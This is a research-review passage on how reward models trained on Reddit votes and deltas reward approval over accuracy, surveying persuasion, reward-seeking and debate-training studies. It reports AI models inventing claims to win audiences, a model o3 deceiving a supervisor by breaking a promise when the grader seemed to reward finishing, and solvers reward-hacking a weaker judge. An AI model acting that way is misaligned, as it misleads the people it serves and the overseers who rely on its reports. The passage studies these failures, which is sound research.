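A concession can be a sign of good reasoning. Suppose a challenger tells the speed-limit poster that a skilled driver may well be safe at 80 miles an hour on an empty road, but that mixed speeds are dangerous in heavy traffic. This shows the poster what remains in dispute. It also leaves the challenger defending a narrower claim, which is more likely to be true. If mixed speeds are dangerous on every road, they are also dangerous on busy ones, so the claim about busy roads is at least as probable as the claim about all roads.

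The same concession can also be a tactic. Musi and colleagues quote Chaïm Perelman, a theorist of rhetoric, who observed that people who concede a point make their position easier to defend and display their fairness. A challenger could concede something that never mattered, then use the goodwill to get the poster to accept a claim they would otherwise have examined. Under the definition of manipulation used here, the concession is manipulative if it replaces the poster's judgement of the reasons instead of helping it.

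Some evidence suggests that rebutting objections matters more than conceding them. In an earlier experiment that Musi and colleagues describe, readers gave higher ratings to essays that raised opposing arguments and rebutted them. Adding a concession before the rebuttal didn't make the arguments seem better. But those readers weren't defending their own views, so they had less reason to care whether the writer was polite.

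Tan and colleagues found that successful arguments began with calmer words, which is open to the same two readings. An angry opening may make a poster defensive and less willing to consider a sound argument, in which case calm would help accuracy. A calm opening might also make a weak argument seem well thought out.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could take a set of true arguments and a set of false ones and write a second version of each with a concession or a calmer tone. If the change mainly helped the true arguments, it would be improving people's judgement. If it helped both equally, training a model for approval would reward the change just as much when the model was wrong.

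## What a reward model learns from a debate community's votes

Reddit doesn't record why readers vote for a reply, so a concession that clarified the dispute may earn the same score as one that only made the reader less skeptical. A reward model trained on those scores would learn to reward both.

### From a vote to a reward

Let r(A) be the score that the reward model gives to reply A. Developers usually assume that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

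P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a large gap gives one close to 0 or 1. The Elo formula for debaters is the same equation on a different scale.

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores the vivid reply in the speed-limit thread 1.2 and the numbered list 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that readers prefer the vivid reply is 69%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the vivid reply got more votes, the penalty is −ln(0.69), or 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the list got more votes, the penalty is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction more than twice as strongly.

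Over many comparisons, the gap between two replies' scores settles near the logarithm of the odds that readers prefer one to the other. If readers choose the more definitive of two otherwise similar replies 58% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, which represents this mild preference correctly. But developers who always keep the higher-scoring reply would get the definitive one every time, even though readers choose it only 58% of the time.

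### Early experiments with Reddit votes

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Reddit votes. They wanted to train preference models, another name for reward models, with less human feedback, which is expensive to collect. They first trained the models on millions of public comparisons and then on a small set for a particular task.

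Their Reddit data had 1.1 million training pairs. The two halves of a pair differed only in the final comment, and the comment with more upvotes counted as better. The pairs came from about fifty forums that the researchers believed had the best data. These included ChangeMyView, but also forums for amusing thoughts and mildly interesting pictures.

They also took 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and scored each answer as

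log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An accepted answer with 7 upvotes gets the same score as an unaccepted one with 15, so the asker's approval raises the score about as much as doubling the votes. The Reddit labels included no such bonus, although deltas could have been used as one on ChangeMyView.

Training on a mixture of Reddit, StackExchange and Wikipedia data helped the larger models learn later tasks, such as comparing summaries, from fewer examples. It helped more when the researchers replaced the rankings with labels of good and bad. This change raised accuracy on the later tasks by about 5 percentage points when only 500 pairs were available. The researchers suspect that models trained on rankings had to unlearn an order that didn't suit the new task. Votes seem to contain some general information about quality, mixed with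 each site's own tastes.

Askell and colleagues didn't train a language model against these preference models. Their experiments can't show what data Anthropic uses today.

### How Stanford's dataset infers a preference

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) is a public collection of 385,563 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums. ChangeMyView supplies 41,646 of them (10.8%), the fourth-largest share, after forums on engineering, cooking and baking. Stanford looked for communities that value helpful answers with some objective basis. ChangeMyView fits less well than a science forum, since most of its posts defend value judgements or policies.

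Earlier comments get more views and so tend to collect more votes, but Askell and colleagues describe no correction for this. SHP includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, because longer exposure can't explain its lead. SHP's documentation is inconsistent about this rule. The list of selection criteria says the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other, while the summary says the opposite. The summary is correct, because the data field that gives the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other is never negative.

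The rule removes one bias but discards a lot of information. Suppose a post gets a reply at 10:00 that ends up with 200 points, another at 11:00 with 40 and a third at 12:00 with 90. The rule keeps only the comparison in which the third reply beats the second. The first reply scored highest but doesn't appear in any pair. Early challengers on ChangeMyView also win the most deltas, so the dataset probably omits many of the forum's most successful arguments.

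Two other choices in the dataset's design make it harder for a reward model to learn about accuracy. Every comment has a score of at least 2, so the dataset excludes replies that readers voted below that for making false claims. Links were one of the more promising signs of accuracy in winning replies, but Stanford removed the addresses behind most of them and kept only the linked words. Someone voting on Reddit could open the source, but a reward model trained on this text can't distinguish a link to crash statistics from a link to an unrelated page.

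### Votes that follow other votes

Because Reddit displays scores publicly, readers' votes aren't independent. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the first three readers of one happen to upvote it. Later readers see 4 points beside that reply and 1 beside the other, and some upvote the first because of its higher score. The final scores might be 60 and 20. A reward model trained on this pair would learn that readers clearly preferred the first reply, even though most of the gap resulted from three early votes.

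Stanford calls this a herding effect and says it is unclear whether the effect on readers' preferences is temporary or permanent. The documentation warns that a model trained on these votes may be bad at predicting what people would choose independently. This matters for AI debate because a judge would normally decide without seeing how others voted.

Herding doesn't necessarily favour false replies. Later voters may do better by following early voters who know the subject well than by judging for themselves. But hundreds of later votes may also repeat an early mistake, so a large lead is weaker evidence than the same lead among independent voters.

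### How well a model can predict the votes

Stanford trained two reward models, called SteamSHP, on this data and on people's comparisons of chatbot responses. The larger one picked the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller one scored 72.0% overall and 69.8% on ChangeMyView, according to its documentation, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*.

These figures, which machine-learning researchers call accuracy, measure agreement with votes. A reward model could reach 100% and still score a false reply higher wherever voters preferred it. Stanford NLP notes that most comments don't cite sources, except in AskHistorians, a history forum where moderators expect citations. It adds that models optimized for human preference can become too eager to please, at the expense of the truth.

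In one example from the documentation, someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5 asks what to do with them. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. The other reads "Lime marmalade lol", which SteamSHP-Large picks as the better response. The advice about freezing is arguably more useful, though neither reply is false and one example can't establish a pattern.

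Developers score a single reply by comparing it with a blank one. Nearly every reply gets between 0.8 and 1.0 because almost anything beats a blank, so the freezing advice's score of 0.86 is not unusually high. The score is useful for ranking replies, but not for deciding whether a reply is good.

SteamSHP's input is also limited to about 400 words, including the post and both replies. Stanford recommends shortening the post first, so the model may have to compare two rebuttals without the whole argument they are rebutting. This resembles the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the reward model was never given the passage that contained the answer. Stanford excluded about a tenth of the test pairs because they were too long even after shortening.

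Stanford also limited SteamSHP's training pairs from SHP to those in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score. Stronger preferences are easier to learn, but herding also widens the gap between scores, so this filter may keep some of the pairs that herding affected most.

Irrelevant wording can also affect reward models trained on SHP. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes tests on four of the SHP subreddits, not including ChangeMyView. In one test, the researchers added a short phrase to the start of the preferred reply and a different phrase to the start of the other. The reward model then agreed with the voters only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

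### When bystanders decide

When the label is an upvote score instead of a delta, the poster has at most one vote among many. Suppose a patient explanation wins a delta and 15 points, and a later, wittier reply changes nobody's mind but gets 240 points. SHP would label the witty reply as better.

Direct replies on the forum must challenge or question the post, so few of the replies used to train a reward model simply agree with the poster. This may not prevent sycophancy, because voters who already disagree with the poster can upvote a reply for expressing their own opinion. A model trained on these votes could learn to contradict the person it is answering while flattering the voters. On debate.org, the points readers awarded also followed their existing views.

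Votes are attractive mainly because they are plentiful. Tan and colleagues built 4,263 matched pairs from deltas, about a tenth of the number ChangeMyView contributes to SHP. Developers could extract more pairs from existing records. The part of Tan and colleagues' collection that Freeborn and colleagues studied has 293,297 comments under 3,051 posts, with labels showing which comments convinced the poster. But few of those comments won a delta, and a reply without one may have failed only because the poster had stopped reading.

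Training on deltas would bring the reward closer to actual persuasion, but a poster awards the same delta whether they abandon a true belief because of an invented statistic or a false belief because of a real one. Votes might be more accurate than deltas on some factual questions, if many voters know the subject and the poster doesn't.

### What a vote-trained model scores highly

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined what people reward in seven datasets, including SHP. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, and used a language model to describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

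| Feature of a Reddit reply | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| A definitive answer without qualifications | +8 | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

These figures cover SHP as a whole, so they may not describe ChangeMyView well. That subreddit's rules remove comments that contribute nothing meaningful, which may include one-line jokes. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis, so we can't tell whether definitive answers won because they were right.

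The researchers point out that a reward model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's preferences. For example, Reddit's experts might write informally, and voters might reward their expertise without caring about the slang. A reward model could still give higher scores to slang, and a language model trained against it could learn the slang without the expertise.

Different audiences reward different things. In another of the seven datasets, where people compared chatbots' responses on topics including controversial ones, asserting a definitive opinion reduced a response's chance of winning by 8 points. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, found similar variation within Reddit when they predicted votes in 45 communities. Wordiness mattered most in AskHistorians, while sarcasm mattered most in a forum for stories about spitefully following instructions to the letter.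 Their model's 19 attributes included humour, politeness and empathy but not factual correctness, which they acknowledge can affect preferences.

Li and colleagues also tested whether predictions held up over time. A standard reward model trained on comments from 2022 matched the votes 80.9% of the time in the main test, but only 56.2% of the time on comments from January 2023. Adding posting times to the training data made the drop smaller. If the model had mainly learned to recognise correct or well-reasoned replies, we would expect a smaller drop than this. Much of what it learned may have concerned passing topics, running jokes or the timing of comments.

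A community's values can change which answer scores higher. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) collected over a million comparisons from 187 subreddits, using the same timing rule as Stanford. Reward models trained on them agreed with the votes 63–66% of the time. Adding the subreddit's name raised agreement by about one percentage point for forums on politics, gender and history, and by less for science and finance. *COMPO* left out all comments containing web addresses, so these reward models couldn't learn to reward sources either.

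Kumar and colleagues then trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. They trained one version with the subreddit's name and another without it. GPT-4 judged which version's answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit, and on political questions it chose the version with the name 59.7% of the time. When the researchers gave that version the name of a random political subreddit, its answers won only 41.2% of the time against those it wrote with the correct name.

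These results show that a model can learn to write for a particular audience, but the researchers didn't measure whether its answers were true. Many of the questions were matters of opinion, where different communities can reasonably prefer different answers. On factual questions, if two communities reward contradictory answers, at least one is rewarding a false answer. Kumar and colleagues warn that models tailored to a community could reinforce echo chambers.

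Votes do reward some useful qualities. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed votes from a forum for academics in a later version of Stanford's dataset. Voters there prioritised replies that answered the main question. When the researchers asked language models to write replies that deserved different scores, the models mostly made the ones meant to score higher longer. The models therefore had a stronger preference for length than the voters did.

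A reward model that gives high scores to jokes or unqualified answers may be working as designed. Shapira and colleagues contrast it with a program that checks answers against a known standard, which would prefer wrong answers only if someone had specified the check badly. A reward model learns to match people's preferences, so it inherits their biases even with unlimited data. More votes from the same community would make its predictions of the community's choices more reliable without making those choices more accurate.

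### Who has trained on this data

Researchers were still using SHP in 2026. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model's responses towards what people prefer, uses 1,000 random examples from SHP's full test set, about a tenth of which probably came from ChangeMyView. For *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), researchers trained models on replies from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. These research experiments are not evidence that leading AI companies rely on SHP for their products.

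An experiment at the University of Zurich seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a language model for approval on ChangeMyView. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas and posted its replies on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025. They compared the fine-tuned model with models that saw only the post and with models that also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics. In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament.

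| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| Models that also received guesses about the poster | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The model trained on winning comments did much better than human users but only about half as well as the models without this training. The other two conditions drew on three different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training or show that optimizing for deltas makes a model less persuasive. The training also had GPT-4o imitate winning replies without seeing any losing ones, so it couldn't learn how the two differed. Askell and colleagues had found that learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation on tasks where answers vary by degree.

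A researcher reviewed each reply for harmful or unethical content before it was posted, but the results include no measure of factual accuracy. The forum's users didn't know they were taking part, and the researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, as The Decoder reported in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model on ChangeMyView's votes or deltas and then measures its accuracy. An easier first step would be to test the reward model alone. Researchers could write a true and a false reply to each of several hundred factual posts, matched for length and tone, and count how often the true one scored higher. They would then have to repeat the test on replies from a language model trained to score well on that reward model.

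The nearest evidence comes from models trained for persuasion on other data. *ToMAP* (2025) rewarded a model for how far it moved a listener's attitude towards a claim, so the reward came from the listener rather than from bystanders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive, including using a reward model, tended to make their claims less accurate.

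## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to win approval

Political conversations allow a more direct test than ChangeMyView's records, because researchers can choose which model a person talks to, measure how far the person's opinion moves and check the model's claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025; the journal version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). They tested 19 language models on 707 political positions and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The article counts 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 individuals. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so the model only had to convince its listener.

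### How the persuasion experiments worked

UK adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 7 points means that people ended up 7 points closer to the model's position than they otherwise would have.

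Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making open-weight Llama models more persuasive. In one, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier round. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much the listener's belief would change. The persuading model then generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This reward model is more like one trained on deltas than one trained on upvotes, because it predicts a change of mind in the person being persuaded.

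To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the factual claims from each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 came from a single version of GPT-4o, so we know less about how well the scoring worked on messages from other models.

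### Gains in persuasion and losses in accuracy

The table shows four of the comparisons, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models select replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive dialogues | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the version from August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
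| The largest Llama model gets instructions to fabricate information, not just to use it | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, from a baseline of 7.3 points, and made their claims slightly less accurate. This is direct evidence that selecting for approval can lower accuracy. Every model in the comparison already had instructions to persuade, so this loss doesn't include any accuracy lost because of those instructions.

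Imitation made the models more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive. Many of the dialogues they imitated probably came from GPT-4o, and the Llama models may have picked up some of its accuracy.

Persuasion and accuracy also rose together across models of different sizes that the researchers had trained in the same way. Each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added 1.83 points of persuasion, and larger models made accurate claims more often. A more capable model can presumably draw on more facts that support its case. Persuasion and accuracy therefore don't always compete, and whether they do depends largely on how a model becomes more persuasive.

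The reward model helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 less, raising their persuasive effect by an average of 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because these models write more consistent replies. As in the simple model of selection above, picking the best candidate achieves little if the candidates are nearly the same.

The change between the two versions of GPT-4o is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret. Both versions are probably about the same size, so OpenAI's later training seems the most likely explanation. But the researchers couldn't see what that training rewarded, and it may have had little to do with approval.

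### Why denser arguments persuade more

In each conversation, the model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both worked less well than the simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. Similarly, longer replies with more new content tend to win on ChangeMyView.

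Asking models for more facts also made their claims less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A listener would hear at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. A model that has to produce 25 facts in favour of one position may run out of facts it can recall reliably.

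The number of claims seems to explain only a small part of the reward model's success. Using the reward model to select replies added 1.15 claims to the average conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough because the eight instructions differ in more than the number of claims they produce, but the reward model was probably selecting mainly for something else, such as which facts a reply used or how it presented them. We can't tell from the experiment whether this helped listeners judge the issue or made them less careful.

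### Whether inaccurate claims are what persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports two tests of why persuasive models might make more false claims. Both favour the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims of every kind, rather than a result of false claims being more convincing than true ones.

In one test, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. In the other, they compared all the conditions in each experiment, holding the total number of claims constant, and found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive.

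Neither test is very strong. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims. We wouldn't expect such a small change to make a visible difference in persuasion, even if false claims were considerably more convincing than true ones. The comparison across conditions uses averages, so it can't show which claims changed anyone's mind.

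If false claims add nothing to persuasion, developers could penalise them in training without making the model much less convincing. But if false claims are what persuades people, rewarding persuasion would work directly against that penalty, and more optimization pressure would make the conflict worse.

The researchers also used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be, based on its language model, instructions and training, and picked out the 500 with the highest predictions. The last two rows below are approximate because they are products of the averages above them.

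| | Average conversation | Conversations expected to persuade most |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.8 |

People in the most persuasive conversations heard over three times as many accurate claims as people in the average conversation, but over seven times as many inaccurate ones. We don't know whether they came away better or worse informed, because the experiments measured the accuracy of the models' claims but not of the listeners' resulting beliefs. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained a month later. Other researchers found in 2026 that persuaders trained by reinforcement learning can make a listening language model less accurate by talking it out of correct answers.

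### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's approval instead of only selecting among the models' replies. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.

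For each source, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In the other, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked new outputs for several kinds of harmful content.

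The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. After text feedback, Llama won 54.9% of the votes against its untrained version, 4.9 points above an even split, and its disinformation rose by 26.2%. The 22.3% rise is from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points after rejection fine-tuning. The table below matches each gain with the change in the same model, using text feedback throughout.

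| Task and type of harm | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained version | Outputs flagged before training | Outputs flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
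| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Some of the relative changes look large because the harms were rare before training. The 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more sales pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The rise in flagged social-media posts from Qwen, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, is more convincing. Llama's posts won more approval after training, but GPT-4o flagged fewer of them.

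"Disinformation" also has an unusually narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss a false statement that contained no numbers. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. The source doesn't support that figure, but it doesn't rule it out. People checked 20 examples for each type of harm and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o applied the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that every flagged number was false.

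A clearer example comes from the sales task, where a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Real customers might well buy the case for that reason and be disappointed.

Even so, the flagged statements can explain only a small part of the gain in approval. The share of Llama's speeches with unsupported numbers rose by 1.33 points. If every additional speech of this kind won all of the votes instead of half, they would add about 0.67 points to Llama's vote share, out of a total gain of 4.9. The same calculation for Qwen's social-media posts gives about 1.6 out of 7.5 points. The rest must have come from something GPT-4o didn't flag as a false number, which could be anything from clearer writing to exaggeration.

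### How far the simulated audience can stand in for people

El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the audience. This is a serious limitation, because training may have taught the models what appeals to it rather than to people. GPT-4o-mini played characters described in short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When the researchers replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, the models still gained approval, but the harms changed.

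| Type of harm | Average change with biographies | Average change with demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Only misrepresentation and populist language rose substantially with both audiences. Populist language, such as the phrase "take back", is a matter of style, so an accurate speech can contain it. The finding that disinformation wins votes seems to depend heavily on who the simulated voters are.

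The researchers did test the sales pitches on people. Participants compared descriptions Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The gain in approval carried over to real people in this task. But the choices came from only 38 people, and the statistical test treated each choice as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

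The participants also saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't reject a pitch for misdescribing the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims. Training on the choices of people who had used the products might produce more accurate pitches than training on a simulated audience.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might learn to work out what its grader wants and then provide it, which is a more general strategy than adding facts or exaggerating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that does what the grader wants behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

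To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Neither style is better, so any difference in how the two copies write code should show whose preference has more influence. The basic measure is

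gap = share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share using double quotes when leadership prefers them

If the shares are 70% and 20%, for example, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed leadership instead, the gap would be negative. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might suspect a test and choose the answer it expected the testers to want.

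Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, whether the documents described its preferences as conflicting with what users wanted, what OpenAI's leadership wanted or what an invented European law required. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, which suggests that training had made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

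They then used the method to study honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

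The later version was more likely than the early one to act in whichever way seemed to be rewarded, whether honest or dishonest. Before training on any of the documents, it broke its promise about 87% of the time, so most of the difference in its behavior between the two conditions came from the documents about rewarding honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

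If training for a judge's approval had the same effect, the model's accuracy would depend on what it predicted the judge would notice. It might argue honestly before a judge who checked its sources and invent evidence for one who didn't. Developers who tested it only with the careful judge would overestimate its honesty.

This is an extrapolation, because automated graders, not people, scored o3's work during training. The experiment also covered only one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The invented documents may have affected the model in other ways too, since both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before. But that side effect can't easily explain why the difference between the two sets was so much larger for the later version.

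### Trained error and trained manipulation

If a model becomes less accurate when trained to win approval, it may have learned to make mistakes or to manipulate people. It learns to make mistakes when the replies that win approval happen to contain more of them. For example, listeners might like detailed answers, and a model that adds detail might make more mistakes. It learns to manipulate people when training favours a method because that method bypasses their judgement.

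The three experiments bear differently on the three claims about approval.

| Experiment | Approval raises persuasiveness more than accuracy | Approval lowers accuracy | Approval teaches manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model with Llama | Supported | Supported, with a small loss | Not shown |
| El and Zou, simulated audiences | Approval rose, but they did not measure overall accuracy | Mixed evidence | Not shown |
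| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Not tested | Not tested | Shows deception, but without training on people's approval |

The reward model result is the clearest evidence here that selecting for approval lowers accuracy, since accuracy barely changed in the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou. The evidence suggests trained error rather than manipulation, because the more persuasive conditions produced more claims of every kind and the false ones didn't seem to add to the persuasion. Manipulation remains possible, since someone who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can't check them all and may be persuaded by the quantity. But a position with plenty of evidence behind it also deserves more confidence, so being persuaded by many claims isn't necessarily a failure of judgement.

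El and Zou's examples of unsupported numbers and invented product details are errors of fact. A customer who buys the watch case because of the silicone claim has been misled, whether or not the model internally represented the claim as false. But to establish that training produced manipulation, the researchers would have to show that such claims won approval by exploiting the audience, and the rates of these claims in their tables are too low to account for most of the gain in approval.

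The broken promises are harder to describe as errors. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration, the model calls its plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning before carrying it out. The false promise misleads the supervisor about what the model will do. But the supervisor's approval wasn't the reward, and the model had learned from the documents what the grader would reward. The experiment therefore shows that a model can deceive someone to get a reward it expects, but not that training on people's approval would teach it to do so.

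Researchers could combine these approaches by training a model to change people's minds, then leading one copy to believe that listeners will check its claims and another to believe that they won't. If both copies made false claims equally often, errors learned in training would be the more likely explanation. If the false claims largely disappeared in the copy that expected checking, the model would be using them selectively. Researchers could then replace the false claims with true ones of similar length and detail to test whether the falsehoods had persuaded listeners.

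## Whether an opposing debater prevents the loss during training

The models that learned to persuade voters and customers had no opponent to expose their false claims. Khan and colleagues found that an opponent could make persuasive models more useful to a judge, but they selected among arguments rather than training the debaters on the verdicts. An opponent that protects the judge early in training might stop doing so later.

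### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces human raters. The team trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in a school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run.

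In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic first wrote an objection to the solution, and the judge read both. One model learned both roles. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the roles split the reward:

solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r

where r is the share of verdicts that accept the solution. If six of the eight accept it, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one.

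The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. When the solver was trained for the judge's approval without a critic, its accuracy peaked about six percentage points above the judge's, then fell while the reward kept rising. This is good evidence that training for approval can lower accuracy, but developers who stopped training at the peak would have seen only a benefit.

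To track how reliable the judge was, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the solver then learns to make every solution more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right ones and 24 wrong ones. The solver's average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.92, but the MCC would fall to 0.29.

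In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. This stability would be most valuable on tasks without known answers, where developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

Simply giving the judge two solutions to compare did not have this effect. In a preliminary test, the team rewarded the solution the judge preferred, much as votes reward one Reddit reply over another. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

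### How much accuracy the critic recovered

The team also trained a solver directly on the correct answers, to estimate the best result it could hope for.

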